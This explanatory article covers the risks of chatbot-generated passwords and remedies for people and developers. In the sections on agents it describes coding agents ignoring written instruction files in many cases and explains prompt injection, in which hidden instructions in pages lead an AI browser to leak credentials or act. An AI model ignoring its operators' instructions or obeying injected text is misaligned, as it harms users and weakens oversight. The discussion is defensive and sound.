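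Many people already have a password manager that came with their device. *Passkeys*, a page from the UK government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, lists Apple Passwords, Google Password Manager and Samsung Pass as examples. NIST requires services to let people use password managers, and notes that people who have one are more likely to choose strong passwords, particularly if the manager includes a generator.

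A password manager also helps against phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into entering their login details. It saves each password with the real site's address, so it normally won't offer to fill in that password at a different address. But the user can still copy the password into a fake site by hand, and NIST doesn't count any password as resistant to phishing.

The main drawback of a password manager is that one vault holds all of a user's passwords. Turner notes that the password manager LastPass suffered a major attack in August 2022 and advises users to choose a strong master password, the one that opens the vault. An attacker who steals a copy of an encrypted vault may be able to test master passwords offline, where a code sent to the owner's phone doesn't protect it. An AI-generated master password would therefore put every other password at risk.

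Many password managers copy the vault between devices through an online account, which also needs protection. In May 2026, Authsignal, which sells login software, summarised an NCSC technical paper. According to the summary, Apple, Google and Microsoft all required two-factor authentication on these accounts when the NCSC reviewed them in 2025, while several others don't require it.

People who don't want a password manager can write their passwords on paper, which an online attacker who guesses AI-made passwords can't read. In *The logic behind three random words*, a 2021 post for the NCSC, Kate R accepts storing passwords on paper or in a browser. She argues that the benefit of having strong, different passwords outweighs the small risk that someone will find them. Turner advises against writing passwords down, but considers a list locked in a safe better than using one weak password for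 every site.

### A different password for every account

When one service leaks its users' passwords, attackers use automated tools to try the same login details elsewhere, an attack called credential stuffing. *Billions of stolen passwords found online*, a page from the New Zealand government's Own Your Online, lists email, social media, shopping, banking and work accounts as common targets. The attack works only if people reuse passwords. Turner warns that small changes to one base password aren't enough, because an attacker who learns the base may work out the rest.

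With a chatbot, a person can follow this rule and still have the same password as a stranger. Irregular's list of 50 Claude passwords contains 18 copies of one string and two copies each of three others. The 50 answers form 1,225 possible pairs, of which 156 match:

(153 + 3) / 1,225 ≈ 0.13

Two people who send that prompt to that model therefore have about a 1 in 8 chance of getting the same password. In the GPT-5.2 list, only 1 of the 1,225 pairs matches. Other prompts and settings would give different rates, but with a secure random generator the chance is practically zero.

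Attackers build guessing lists from leaked passwords and may try a listed password on any account. A stranger's leak can therefore put other people with the same password at risk, even if they used it only once. Credential stuffing doesn't expose them, because it tries the stranger's password only with the stranger's email address.

### Does a long, memorable phrase work?

It depends on who or what picks the words. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре слова вместо Password! Что парольные фразы чинят, а что нет*, a Russian article on what passphrases can and can't fix, describes a method called Diceware, which Arnold Reinhold invented in 1995. The user rolls five dice and looks up the result in a numbered list of 7,776 words, one for each possible outcome (6⁵). Each word adds log₂ 7,776, or about 12.92 bits of entropy, so six words give:

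6 × 12.92 ≈ 77.5 bits

This figure holds even if the attacker has the same list and knows how many words the phrase contains. A high-end graphics card would need about 32,000 years to try every six-word phrase, even if the service hashed passwords with MD5, which is fast to compute.

Counting letters instead of words can make a phrase look much stronger than it is. Antipov criticises a popular calculation that gives a 16-letter phrase about 43 sextillion possibilities by treating every letter as random. An attacker can try whole words, and four words from the list have only about 3.7 quadrillion combinations (52 bits), which is 12 million times fewer. Four words are about as strong as eight random characters, and six words are about as strong as 12.

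Phrases that people make up have no such guarantee. Turner gives "Blue dogs walk backwards" as an example of a good passphrase, but it follows ordinary grammar, so each word limits what is likely to come next. Words that don't form a sentence can also be related. The Department for Education's *Strong passwords* suggests combining three random words and gives the example `CamelThirstChocolate`, in which "thirst" is an obvious association with "camel". Both examples are public, so neither is safe to use.

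A long password can still be weak. Discussing Kaspersky's study of leaked passwords, Antipov reports that more than 20% of the 15-character ones could be cracked in under a minute. He explains that people often build them from two dictionary words and a date. A phrase that someone invents may still be strong, but nobody can calculate its strength from the number of words, because it depends on that person's habits.

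Asking a chatbot for the words brings back the original problem, because the chatbot would favour likely ones. Irregular didn't test passphrases, so the size of the bias is unknown, but the 77.5-bit figure wouldn't apply. Reader's Digest's *Warning* is closer to sound advice than Manthorpe's short version, because it says the words must be random, not a favourite quotation or an easy sentence.

The NCSC recommends making passwords from "three random words". Kate R describes these passwords as "strong enough for many purposes", though she says that those from password managers are stronger. She accepts that attackers have guessing methods designed for three-word passwords, but points out that attackers don't know which people use them. They therefore have to run several methods on a large stolen password file, which takes longer.

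That is a good argument for improving the passwords of a whole population, particularly people who would otherwise choose `Pa55word!`. A three-word phrase gives an individual less protection if the attacker tries such phrases. Three words drawn with dice have only about 39 bits of entropy. One graphics card could try every combination in about two seconds against MD5, or in about a year and a half against bcrypt with a cost factor of 10.

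Six random words are most useful for the few passwords that people must remember, such as the master password for a vault. Some password managers can pick the words, which is easier than rolling 30 dice. Generating several phrases and keeping the most memorable does little harm, since choosing the best of eight reduces the entropy by at most three bits. A manager can generate random characters for all other passwords, since they don't need to be memorable.

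### Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication requires something besides the password, often a code from a text message or an app. An attacker who guesses an AI-made password therefore can't log in with it alone. An authenticator app and the service share a secret key, and each uses it with the current time to calculate the same short code.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of attacks on people's logins. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* says that more than 97% of these attacks use brute force or password spraying. Password spraying means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts, and an attacker might include the password a chatbot generates most often.

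The two figures are consistent, because a second factor stops nearly every attacker who has only a password. But they count attacks, most of which would probably fail anyway, rather than successful break-ins, so they don't show that two-factor authentication would have prevented 99% of the actual harm. Microsoft also sells security products. Microsoft (2026) still counts passkeys and phishing-resistant forms of multi-factor authentication among the best safeguards.

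Phishing is the main way around login codes. An attacker can set up a fake login page that forwards the user's password and code to the real site before the code expires, and the site then logs the attacker in. The NCSC paper, as quoted by Authsignal, puts this technique at only 0.24% of attacks. However, it works against accounts that ordinary guessing can't open, and a stronger password doesn't help.

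Some services ask the user to approve a login by tapping a notification. An attacker who already has the password can send repeated requests until the user gives in and approves one. This accounts for 0.003% of attacks, according to the same paper, but an AI-made password would make it easier to get the password in the first place. NIST no longer accepts a simple tap and instead requires the user to transfer a code between the two devices, which is harder to do by mistake.

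Computer Weekly describes another weakness of text messages, SIM swapping, in which criminals move a victim's phone number to their own SIM card and receive the codes. NIST restricts codes sent over the phone network because of risks like this, and doesn't allow email as a second factor. An authenticator app avoids SIM swapping, although a fake page can still capture its codes. Turner's advice is sensible for people with no better option, because text messages are still much better than a password alone.

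### Passkeys

When someone creates a passkey, their device generates two linked keys. It sends the public key to the service and keeps the private key secret. At each login, the service sends a new piece of data. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the data with the private key. The service then checks the signature with the public key.

A face or fingerprint scan only unlocks a passkey and isn't sent to the website, although Manthorpe's summary of Hann's advice describes passkeys as "face and fingerprint ID". No person or chatbot chooses any part of the key, so an attacker has no likely value to guess. The website stores only a public key, which can't be used to log in if it is stolen. The passkey also works only with the website's real address, so a fake page can't collect a signature that the real website would accept.

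The NCSC now recommends that individuals use passkeys instead of passwords wherever passkeys are available, according to its April 2026 press release *Leave passwords in the past*. It judged passkeys at least as secure as the strongest password combined with two-factor authentication, and usually more secure. Where a service doesn't support passkeys, it recommends a password manager and two-factor authentication, which is close to what Malwarebytes and Curran advise.

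This judgement comes from comparing how each login method stands up to common attacks. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* concludes that all traditional two-factor authentication can be phished and that passkeys do at least as well against every common attack. The comparison doesn't measure how often attackers break into accounts that use each method, but that isn't needed to judge the risk of guessing, because a passkey leaves an attacker nothing practical to guess.

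The NCSC had held back from recommending passkeys a year earlier because of practical problems. *Passkeys not perfect getting better* notes that passkeys assume private access to a device, which doesn't suit households that share a phone or tablet. Since then, it has become possible to move passkeys between Apple and Android phones. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC still doesn't recommend them for business applications, so Curran's advice to employers goes a little further than the official position. Turner also notes that many smaller websites don't support passkeys yet.

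Adding a passkey often leaves the old password active. *Using a passkey to sign in to GOV.UK One Login*, a help page for the UK government's login service, explains that people who lose their device can still sign in with a password and a security code. An attacker can use the same route. The NCSC expects more attacks that push users or services back to a weaker login method, according to Authsignal. Anyone who adds a passkey to an account with an AI-made password should switch off password login, if the service allows it, or replace the password.

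Many people's passkeys sync between devices through an Apple, Google or other account. Authsignal explains this, although it says earlier in the same article that the private key never leaves the device, which isn't true of every passkey. Syncing makes a lost phone less of a problem, but that account becomes one of the most important to protect.

### A worked case with five accounts

Suppose someone asked Claude for a password in five separate chats and used one answer each for their email, bank, social network, online shop and hobby forum. They believe all five passwords are different.

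They should check. If the prompt and settings matched Irregular's, Claude would give its favourite password about 36% of the time. The chance that it appears no more than once in five answers is:

0.64⁵ + 5 × 0.36 × 0.64⁴ ≈ 0.41

So there is about a 59% chance that at least two of the accounts share that password. Searching the chat history for "password" will show the chatbot's answers and may turn up forgotten accounts. The passwords saved in the browser are worth checking too, since an AI browser may have created one while registering an account. People shouldn't delete the chats yet, because a chat may contain the only copy of a password, and many services ask for the current password before changing it.

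The next step is to set up a password manager to store the new passwords. If it syncs through an online account, that account needs a strong password and two-factor authentication or a passkey.

Then they should change the email password, because anyone who controls the email account can often reset the passwords for the other four. Stop! Think Fraud's *Keep criminals out with 2-step verification (2SV)* also singles out email as the account that most needs a second factor. They should let the manager generate the new password, add a passkey if possible, and sign out all other devices. They should also check that the recovery address and phone number are correct, and remove any passkeys they don't recognise. Authsignal reports that the NCSC expects more intruders to register their own passkeys so that they can return after the owner changes the password.

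The bank password is the next one to change, followed by the social network password. Own Your Online suggests this order for exposed passwords. Banks often turn on two-factor authentication by default, but the user should check. A user who can't change every password that day can turn on two-factor authentication for the remaining accounts, which takes a few minutes and blocks most guessing in the meantime.

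The shop and forum passwords can usually wait a day or two. The forum may protect its password file least well, but a break-in there would do the least damage, as long as no other account has the same password. If the forum and the bank share a password, it should be changed first on both, along with the password for any account whose provider has reported a breach. Turner recommends the website Have I Been Pwned for checking whether an email address appears in known breaches. An AI-made password should be replaced even if the site finds nothing, because an attacker can guess it without any breach.

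The old chats still contain the five passwords in readable form, perhaps next to the name of the bank. Anyone who gets into the chatbot account, or uses the same unlocked computer, could find them. Stored copies would expose even a truly random password, so Gemini 3 Pro's warning about servers was partly right.

Users should change the passwords first, which makes every copy of the old ones useless. Once the new passwords work, they can delete the chats. This removes the copies they can see, but they can't check whether the company keeps others. They also shouldn't paste any of the new passwords into a chatbot to ask whether they are strong.

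## How can developers keep agents from inventing credentials?

The most reliable approach is to avoid having the agent choose passwords at all. Deployment software can create a random password when it sets up a server, or the server can accept a short-lived certificate instead. Telling an agent to use a secure random generator helps, but agents don't always follow instructions, and even a random password can end up in code or logs. Developers also have to find and replace the credentials that agents have already written.

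A database password or API key often has less protection than a personal account. A program uses it with nobody present, so there is usually no second factor. The owner may not know the credential exists. Replacing it is also harder, since every program that uses the old value stops working until someone supplies the new one.

Irregular advises developers to have agents use a strong source of randomness, such as `openssl rand`, to generate passwords. It suggests putting this instruction in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, but ranks the file below technical controls that prevent or override passwords an agent makes up. The table shows why the order matters.

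| Remedy | Prevents a predictable password | Keeps the value out of code and agent logs | What enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instruction | Only if the agent follows it | No | Nothing |
| Agent runs a secure generator | Yes | Not by itself | Nothing, unless another check requires it |
| Secrets manager creates the value at deployment | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't read the stored value | The deployment software |
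| Short-lived machine identity | Yes, because there is no password | Yes, if the agent can't read the private key | The server that checks the identity |

### Written instructions

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md file at the start of every conversation, and other agents do the same with AGENTS.md. The model reads the file as part of its input, so an instruction there to use a secure command makes the model more likely to use it but doesn't block other actions. Anthropic's documentation says Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration".

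Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files from 268 software projects with 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in force. They used automated scripts to check 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54% of instructions every time and 37% never.

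The study's 18 security instructions averaged 58.6%, but 18 is too few to say much about security in particular. The other figures are also rough, because half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and one researcher found that only 71% of a sample of the scripts tested their instruction correctly.

The study also excluded instructions that leave no trace in the finished files, such as "run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code for mistakes). An instruction to create passwords with `openssl rand` is similarly hard to check, because a reviewer who sees 16 mixed characters in a file can't tell whether the agent ran the command.

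The wording of the instruction may matter. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. The agents followed instructions that added a step, such as running a check, but not ones that told them to refrain from something. "Run `openssl rand -hex 32` for every new credential" may therefore work better than "never make up a password", though nobody appears to have tested this for passwords. The rule should also be in a file that the agent loads automatically, because agents opened the project's policy file in only 3.5% of 347 runs without extra prompting.

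Agents follow a rule more often when it is checked automatically than when it is only written down. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts instruction files into programs that intercept forbidden commands and inspect new code, then return an error that the agent can act on. Across 300 coding tasks, compliance was 88.3% with these checks and 67.0% with written instructions alone. These figures may not carry over to passwords, because the tasks involved fixing existing projects rather than setting up new servers.

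### Running a secure generator

The command `openssl rand -hex 32` prints a random 64-character string with 256 bits of entropy, too many for an attacker to guess. The string contains only digits and the letters a to f, so it avoids symbols that can break a database connection URL.

The password is then unpredictable but may not be secret. When an agent runs the command in the usual way, the output becomes part of the conversation and goes to the company that runs the model. GitGuardian warns that a password from an AI agent may also remain in a log on the developer's computer. The agent will probably then copy the password into a configuration file, where anyone with access to the project can read it.

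An agent can avoid seeing the password by sending the output straight to a file:

`openssl rand -hex 32 > /srv/app-secrets/db_root`

The conversation then contains the command but not its result. The agent might still open the file later, for example while investigating a failed login. Claude Code's permission rules can deny access to particular files or commands, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces them. Creating the file under a separate system account that the agent can't use is safer still, because otherwise a program the agent writes and runs could read it.

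Some database software can generate its own password, but that password needs the same care. The official MariaDB Docker image has a setting that creates a random root password when the database first starts and prints it in the container's log, where an agent checking for errors would see it.

### One database, before and after

A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials in encrypted form and delivers them to approved programs when they run. If the service also creates the password at deployment, neither the developer nor the agent needs to know it.

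The MariaDB configuration that Irregular collected from a coding agent can serve as the "before" case. With the surrounding lines filled in, it looks like this:

```yaml
services:
  db:
    image: mariadb
    environment:
      MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB
```

A safer version contains the location of the password instead:

```yaml
services:
  db:
    image: mariadb
    environment:
      MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD_FILE: /run/secrets/db_root
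    secrets:
      - db_root
secrets:
  db_root:
    file: /srv/app-secrets/db_root
```

An agent can write all of the second file without choosing a password. At deployment, a script on the server gets a new random value from the secrets manager and saves it as `/srv/app-secrets/db_root`. Docker makes that file available inside the container, and MariaDB reads it when it creates the database. If someone forgets to run the script, the database won't start, rather than starting with a weak default password. In a small project without a secrets manager, the script can run the `openssl` command above instead.

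The password is still readable on the server, so an attacker who gains full control of that machine can get it. The web app should also have its own database account with fewer privileges than root, and it can receive that account's password in the same way.

Password managers now offer something similar for developers' own computers. *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes a connection between Codex and 1Password's store of application credentials. Codex can create and list the names of settings, such as `DATABASE_PASSWORD`, but doesn't receive their values. When the app runs, it reads the values from a temporary `.env` file that exists only in memory.

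The store only helps if Codex uses it. 1Password's setup guide has developers add a written instruction to always use the store for this kind of work. If Codex doesn't follow that instruction, it can still invent a password and write it into an ordinary file. The value in the store must also come from a secure generator.

### Replacing the password with a machine identity

A program can log in without a password if it has a machine identity. When the program starts, the system that runs it issues a certificate, a signed statement that identifies the program. The certificate goes with a private key that software generates at random. A database checks the signature and lets the program in, much as a website does with a passkey. If the certificate expires after an hour, a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

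MariaDB can require a particular certificate for an account, so the app in the example could connect without a password. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each agent its own certificate when it starts and uses it to decide which services that agent may reach.

Someone has to run the system that issues the certificates and protect its signing key, which may be too much work for a small project. Many cloud providers do this for their customers, but an outside service may accept only an API key. An attacker who takes over the program can act under its identity for as long as they control it. As with passkeys, developers also need to disable the old password.

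These methods aren't yet standard for AI agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists automatically expiring credentials as one available protection but finds that agent software still handles secrets in ad hoc ways.

### Checking what an agent writes

Many coding agents support hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points, such as just before the agent changes a file. A hook can block the change even if the model doesn't follow the instructions in CLAUDE.md.

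A hook can catch invented credentials by rejecting any file in which a setting called `PASSWORD`, `SECRET` or `API_KEY` contains an actual value instead of a reference to one. It doesn't have to recognise AI-made passwords, because even a random password doesn't belong there. The hook should also check shell commands, because an agent can use one to create a file. It will miss a password stored under an unusual name.

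GitGuardian recommends its own scanner, ggshield, for passwords that agents generate. However, GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* lists prompts, file reads, shell commands and calls to outside tools among the things ggshield's hooks scan, but not file writes. A password that the model writes into a file could therefore get past these hooks. The standard installation also adds a scan before each Git commit, which could find the password.

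The scanner needs to contact GitGuardian's servers. If it can't, by default it lets the action go ahead with a warning, according to GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools*. Developers can change the setting to block unscanned actions, but this stops the agent whenever the service is unavailable.

Competing products differ in what they enforce. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, has a hook for Claude Code that runs before file reads and writes. For Codex, Sonar scans prompts automatically but relies on written instructions to have files scanned before the agent reads them. GitHub (2026) introduced a scan that an agent can run before a commit, but only in response to a prompt or standing instruction, so it has the same weakness as AGENTS.md. The scan also requires GitHub's Secret Protection product.

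A scan before each commit doesn't depend on which agent wrote the code, but a developer or agent can skip it by adding one option to the commit command. A check on the server that receives the code is harder to avoid. Frequent false alarms can make any of these tools ineffective because, as GitGuardian points out, developers learn to bypass warnings, including real ones.

### Finding and replacing existing credentials

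Irregular recommends that security teams audit and rotate any passwords that a language model or coding agent may have generated. Searching for known openings such as `K7#mP9` will find only a few of them. It is better to search for the places where credentials usually appear:

- Settings with names such as `PASSWORD`, `SECRET`, `TOKEN` and `KEY`, especially in `.env`, JSON, Terraform and Docker files.
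- Database addresses that contain a username and password.
- Fallback values in code, such as the second value in `os.environ.get("API_KEY", "...")` or the text after `:-` in a shell script.
- Older versions of the files, because Git keeps a password after someone deletes it from the latest one.

Automated scanners can help with credentials that have no fixed format. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a check of how the code uses a suspicious string, such as whether it passes the string to a database. In a test on alerts that customers had already identified as false, the check removed about 76%. GitHub doesn't report how many real secrets the check would also dismiss.

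The developer then has to decide which credentials came from a model. The agent's command log may show that it ran `openssl rand`. Without that record, replacing a credential is usually easier than working out where it came from.

The most exposed credentials should come first. A sensible order is:

1. Credentials in public code or shared logs that still work, because nobody has to guess them.
2. Passwords for databases and administration pages that anyone on the internet can reach, and secrets that sign login tokens.
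3. Credentials for internal systems, starting with those that protect customer data or give full control.
4. Passwords for test systems that run only on a developer's computer.

A signing secret belongs near the top of the list even if the code is private, because attackers can test guesses offline. A test password moves up if someone has reused it on a live system.

Changing a password in the configuration file may not change it in the database. MariaDB's Docker package reads `MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD` only when it first creates the database. If a developer later switches to the safer file shown above, `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB` will still open the existing database until someone changes the password inside MariaDB. The developer should then confirm that the old password no longer works.

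To avoid an interruption, a team can create a second database account with a new password, move the app to it and then delete the first account. Replacing a signing secret normally logs everyone out, because the app stops accepting login tokens signed with the old one. To replace an encryption key, the team has to decrypt the stored data with the old key and encrypt it again with the new one before destroying the old key, or the data will be lost.

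### What a blocklist can catch

Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) urged cloud providers to block common credentials that people copy from ChatGPT and Claude. The article also advertises the company's security assessments, but a provider can follow this advice without buying one.

Exact matching works for stock secrets such as `supersecretkey`. When an app starts, it could check its signing secret against a short list of them and exit if it finds a match.

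Random-looking passwords are much harder to list. A blocklist of the 30 different strings in Irregular's Claude sample would miss about half of that model's new passwords, and a similar list for GPT-5.2 would miss nearly all of its new ones. Even with a 70-character set, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` has 1,104 variants that differ by one character (16 positions × 69 alternatives), and each would need its own entry.

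A service can instead reject passwords that contain a fragment known to be common in AI-generated ones. Blocking `vQ7!mZ` would catch 21 of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords on Irregular's list, while a random 20-character password has only about a 1 in 8 billion chance of containing it. But the rule would catch only 6% of the GPT-5.2 passwords that GitGuardian collected.

Shorter fragments catch more AI-generated passwords. Blocking `7!` would reject 52% of the GPT-5.2 passwords in GitGuardian's sample. It would also reject about 1 in 260 random 20-character passwords, which matters little because a password manager can generate another. The rule would still miss nearly half of the GPT-5.2 passwords, and a new model may produce different patterns.

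A blocklist also works only where software checks new passwords. Many databases accept whatever password is in their configuration file, so a blocklist can't replace a secure generator.

### Agents that use stored passwords

Agents also need existing credentials, for example to log in to a website or use a paid service. Even a strong password is at risk if the agent can read it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that such an agent can reveal the password as well as use it. An attacker may exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

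Developers can have a separate program hold the credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare in which the agent sends its request without a key, and a second program adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key but can still send requests through the second program, which limits their destination, number and size. *CapSeal* goes further by allowing only specific actions, but Jin and colleagues present only a prototype and a test plan, with no results yet.

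The password manager 1Password and Anthropic brought a version of this to consumers in July 2026. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, announced a service that lets Claude log in to websites without seeing the user's passwords. It works as follows, according to 1Password's security documentation:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access, giving the site and sometimes a reason.
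2. 1Password shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse.
3. After approval, 1Password sends the login in encrypted form to its own browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the password and submits the form. The extension fills it in only on a website saved with that login.
5. If the login fails, the extension clears the form before Claude starts reading again.

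Claude can see a saved login's name, username or email address, and website, but not its password or one-time code. While Claude controls a browser tab, the extension hides its own buttons in that tab so Claude can't use them to reach other passwords.

The user is still exposed once Claude has logged in, because Claude can do whatever the website allows and 1Password has no control over that. A malicious instruction on a page could lead Claude to change an order or send a message, even if it never sees the password. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* notes that researchers had recently used prompt injection to make AI browsers leak credentials, and that Claude's extension was among those affected. Hiding the password limits that kind of leak, but Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* still warns that browser-based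 AI carries risk.

The website and any code running on its page also receive the password, as they do when a person types it. An attacker who can already run programs on the user's Mac may be able to interfere. Step 4 depends on Anthropic's software to stop reading at the right moment.

Approved access can also last longer than the announcement implies. Cohen and Culea write that access ends when the task is complete. According to the security documentation, the extension deletes the login when Claude signals that it has finished, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. If Claude never sends the signal and the browser stays open, the session could keep access for hours.

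Both companies are describing their own products, and 1Password requires a subscription. The basic design is sound, because a model can't repeat a password it never received. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents something like passkeys. Each service would have a separate key stored in secure hardware, and a person would approve individual actions. This would also eliminate the stored password, but websites would have to adopt it first.

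1Password for Claude covers logging in to existing accounts but not registering new ones. Someone who wants an agent to open an account should first generate the password in the password manager.

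## Can AI companies fix the behaviour in the models?

AI companies can probably fix the behaviour by training models to call a secure random generator whenever someone needs a password. Getting models to write unpredictable characters themselves looks much harder. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, doesn't help enough. Some prompting methods make models' choices more random, but researchers have tested them on choices among a few options, not on passwords. The main AI companies don't appear to have responded publicly to the February findings, and nobody appears to have published a password test of their newest models.

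### What temperature can do

A language model gives every token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Before doing so, it divides each score by the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of one token and pᵢ is its probability. The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. A high temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and makes the probabilities more even, while a low one concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest scores. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token instead.

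Irregular's main test ran at a temperature of 0.7 because the coding agent that wrote the test scripts had chosen this value, and the researchers didn't notice at first. They then tried the lowest and highest temperatures that Claude Opus 4.6 accepts.

| Temperature | Passwords generated | Different strings | Copies of `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 18 |
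| 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Irregular concluded that the output at temperature 1.0 didn't seem significantly different from the main test, but ten passwords are too few to tell. If each of the 16 characters in Claude's most common password were equally predictable and had only one alternative, then by the formula, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 would cut the password's share from 36% to about 11%. Two copies in ten passwords would be unsurprising with either share. Even at 11%, an attacker's first guess would succeed about one time in nine.

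Higher temperatures would flatten the odds further, but only slowly where the model strongly prefers one character. In the GPT-5.2 reply that Irregular examined, the 15th character had a 99.7% chance of being `2`. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If all the alternatives count as one, the chance of a `2` is still:

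√0.997 / (√0.997 + √0.003) ≈ 0.95

If the remaining 0.3% were spread over 69 equally likely characters, the chance of a `2` would fall to about 69%, and the character would have 2.8 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for a truly random one. Very high temperatures also make every other token in the vocabulary more likely, so the reply would start filling with stray words and fragments.

### How well do models pick random numbers?

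Research on simpler random choices suggests that the problem goes well beyond passwords. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, February 2025) reported that models often gave nearly fixed answers when asked for random numbers, and that the favoured answers varied with the model and the language of the prompt. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked OpenAI's older GPT-4o to make several kinds of random choice, 200 times each, at a temperature of 1.0.

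| Request | Favourite answer | Share of answers | Share if random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Coin flip | Heads | 85% | 50% |

When the researchers told the model not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its answers. In some tasks, the scores for the model's two most likely answers were 14 points apart. Getting it to choose one 70% of the time and the other 30% would require a temperature of 14 / ln(0.7/0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

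Newer models have the same difficulty. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions, such as the bell curve. When the researchers requested 1,000 numbers one at a time, ten models failed the statistical test for every distribution. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, and the best passed 40% of the tests. A model can see its earlier numbers in a long reply and balance them, but that doesn't help someone who asks for one password.

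*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems, collecting 100 separate answers to each. A real random generator passes every problem, but no model passed more than 40%. More capable models aren't necessarily more random, since GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller open model, passed 18%. Letting models reason first raised some scores but didn't fix the behaviour.

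*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) goes further, stating that "Language models cannot be random." Hryszko scored how concentrated several open models' token probabilities were, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (certain). The larger transformers, the usual type of language model, scored about 0.30 even with meaningless prompts, and asking for randomness barely changed the score.

That score is a poor guide to passwords, however, because it compares the model with an even spread over its entire vocabulary, while a password needs an even spread over only about 70 characters. A model with a 128,000-token vocabulary that did this perfectly would score about 0.64, which looks worse than the models in the study. Hryszko also found that temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3 hardly affected transformers, but the formula shows that a higher temperature flattens any uneven set of probabilities. Hryszko apparently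 measured the probabilities before the software applied the temperature.

### Training makes the bias worse

AI companies first train a model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions. The second stage, called instruction tuning, appears to make models worse at choosing randomly. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, and in all 15 usable pairs the tuned model spread its number choices less evenly.

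Jang and colleagues measured the effect stage by stage in OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from each step of training. The share of answers that would have to change to match the requested odds rose from 24% before instruction tuning to 32%, 41% and 44% over the next three stages. A version of another model, Qwen2.5, with extensive extra training on code but no instruction tuning was no worse than the original.

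Companies might be able to reduce the bias by changing how they train models, and Zhao and colleagues say their results don't rule out better sampling in future models. But the untuned models were biased too, and only partly reducing the bias wouldn't make the passwords safe, because a password needs a nearly even choice at every character.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Irregular says that the weakness is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments", but it doesn't describe testing any prompt designed to make the characters more random. Jang and colleagues did test such prompts on simple choices. They told the model about its bias, showed it examples and had it reason through a sampling procedure. The best result only reduced the share of answers that would have had to change to match the correct odds to 43%, from 52% with a plain request. The same model could describe those odds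 almost perfectly, but its answers didn't follow them.

A method from the Japanese company Sakana AI worked much better. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then calculate its answer from it. To choose between rock, paper and scissors, for example, a model can add up the numeric codes of all the characters, divide by three and use the remainder. A bias towards certain characters then has much less effect on the answer, because many characters contribute to the sum.

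This cut the error score of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 106 to 5 when it had to choose rock, paper and scissors with equal odds. A real random generator scored about 3. The model also did about as well as its opponents in 100-round matches against programs designed to exploit predictable players. Irregular's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of random choice.

A password needs far more randomness than these games do. An even choice among three options takes about 1.6 bits of entropy, and the study's largest choice, among 64 words, takes six bits. A random 16-character password takes 98 bits. A fixed calculation can spread the entropy in a string more evenly but can't add any. If a model's string has 20 bits of entropy, a password calculated from it has at most 20 bits, however random it looks.

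Irregular estimated that GPT-5.2 produces about one bit of entropy per character. At that rate, the model would need to write about 100 characters first, then turn them into 16 unrelated choices without systematic mistakes. Misaki and Akiba report one failure in which a model's strings kept starting with the same digit. The model used only the start of the string, so its answers were biased too.

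In another of their experiments, longer reasoning at a temperature of zero made a model's strings more complex and harder to compress. But an attacker who ran the same model with the same prompt and settings could get the same strings, so the added complexity wouldn't make them secure passwords.

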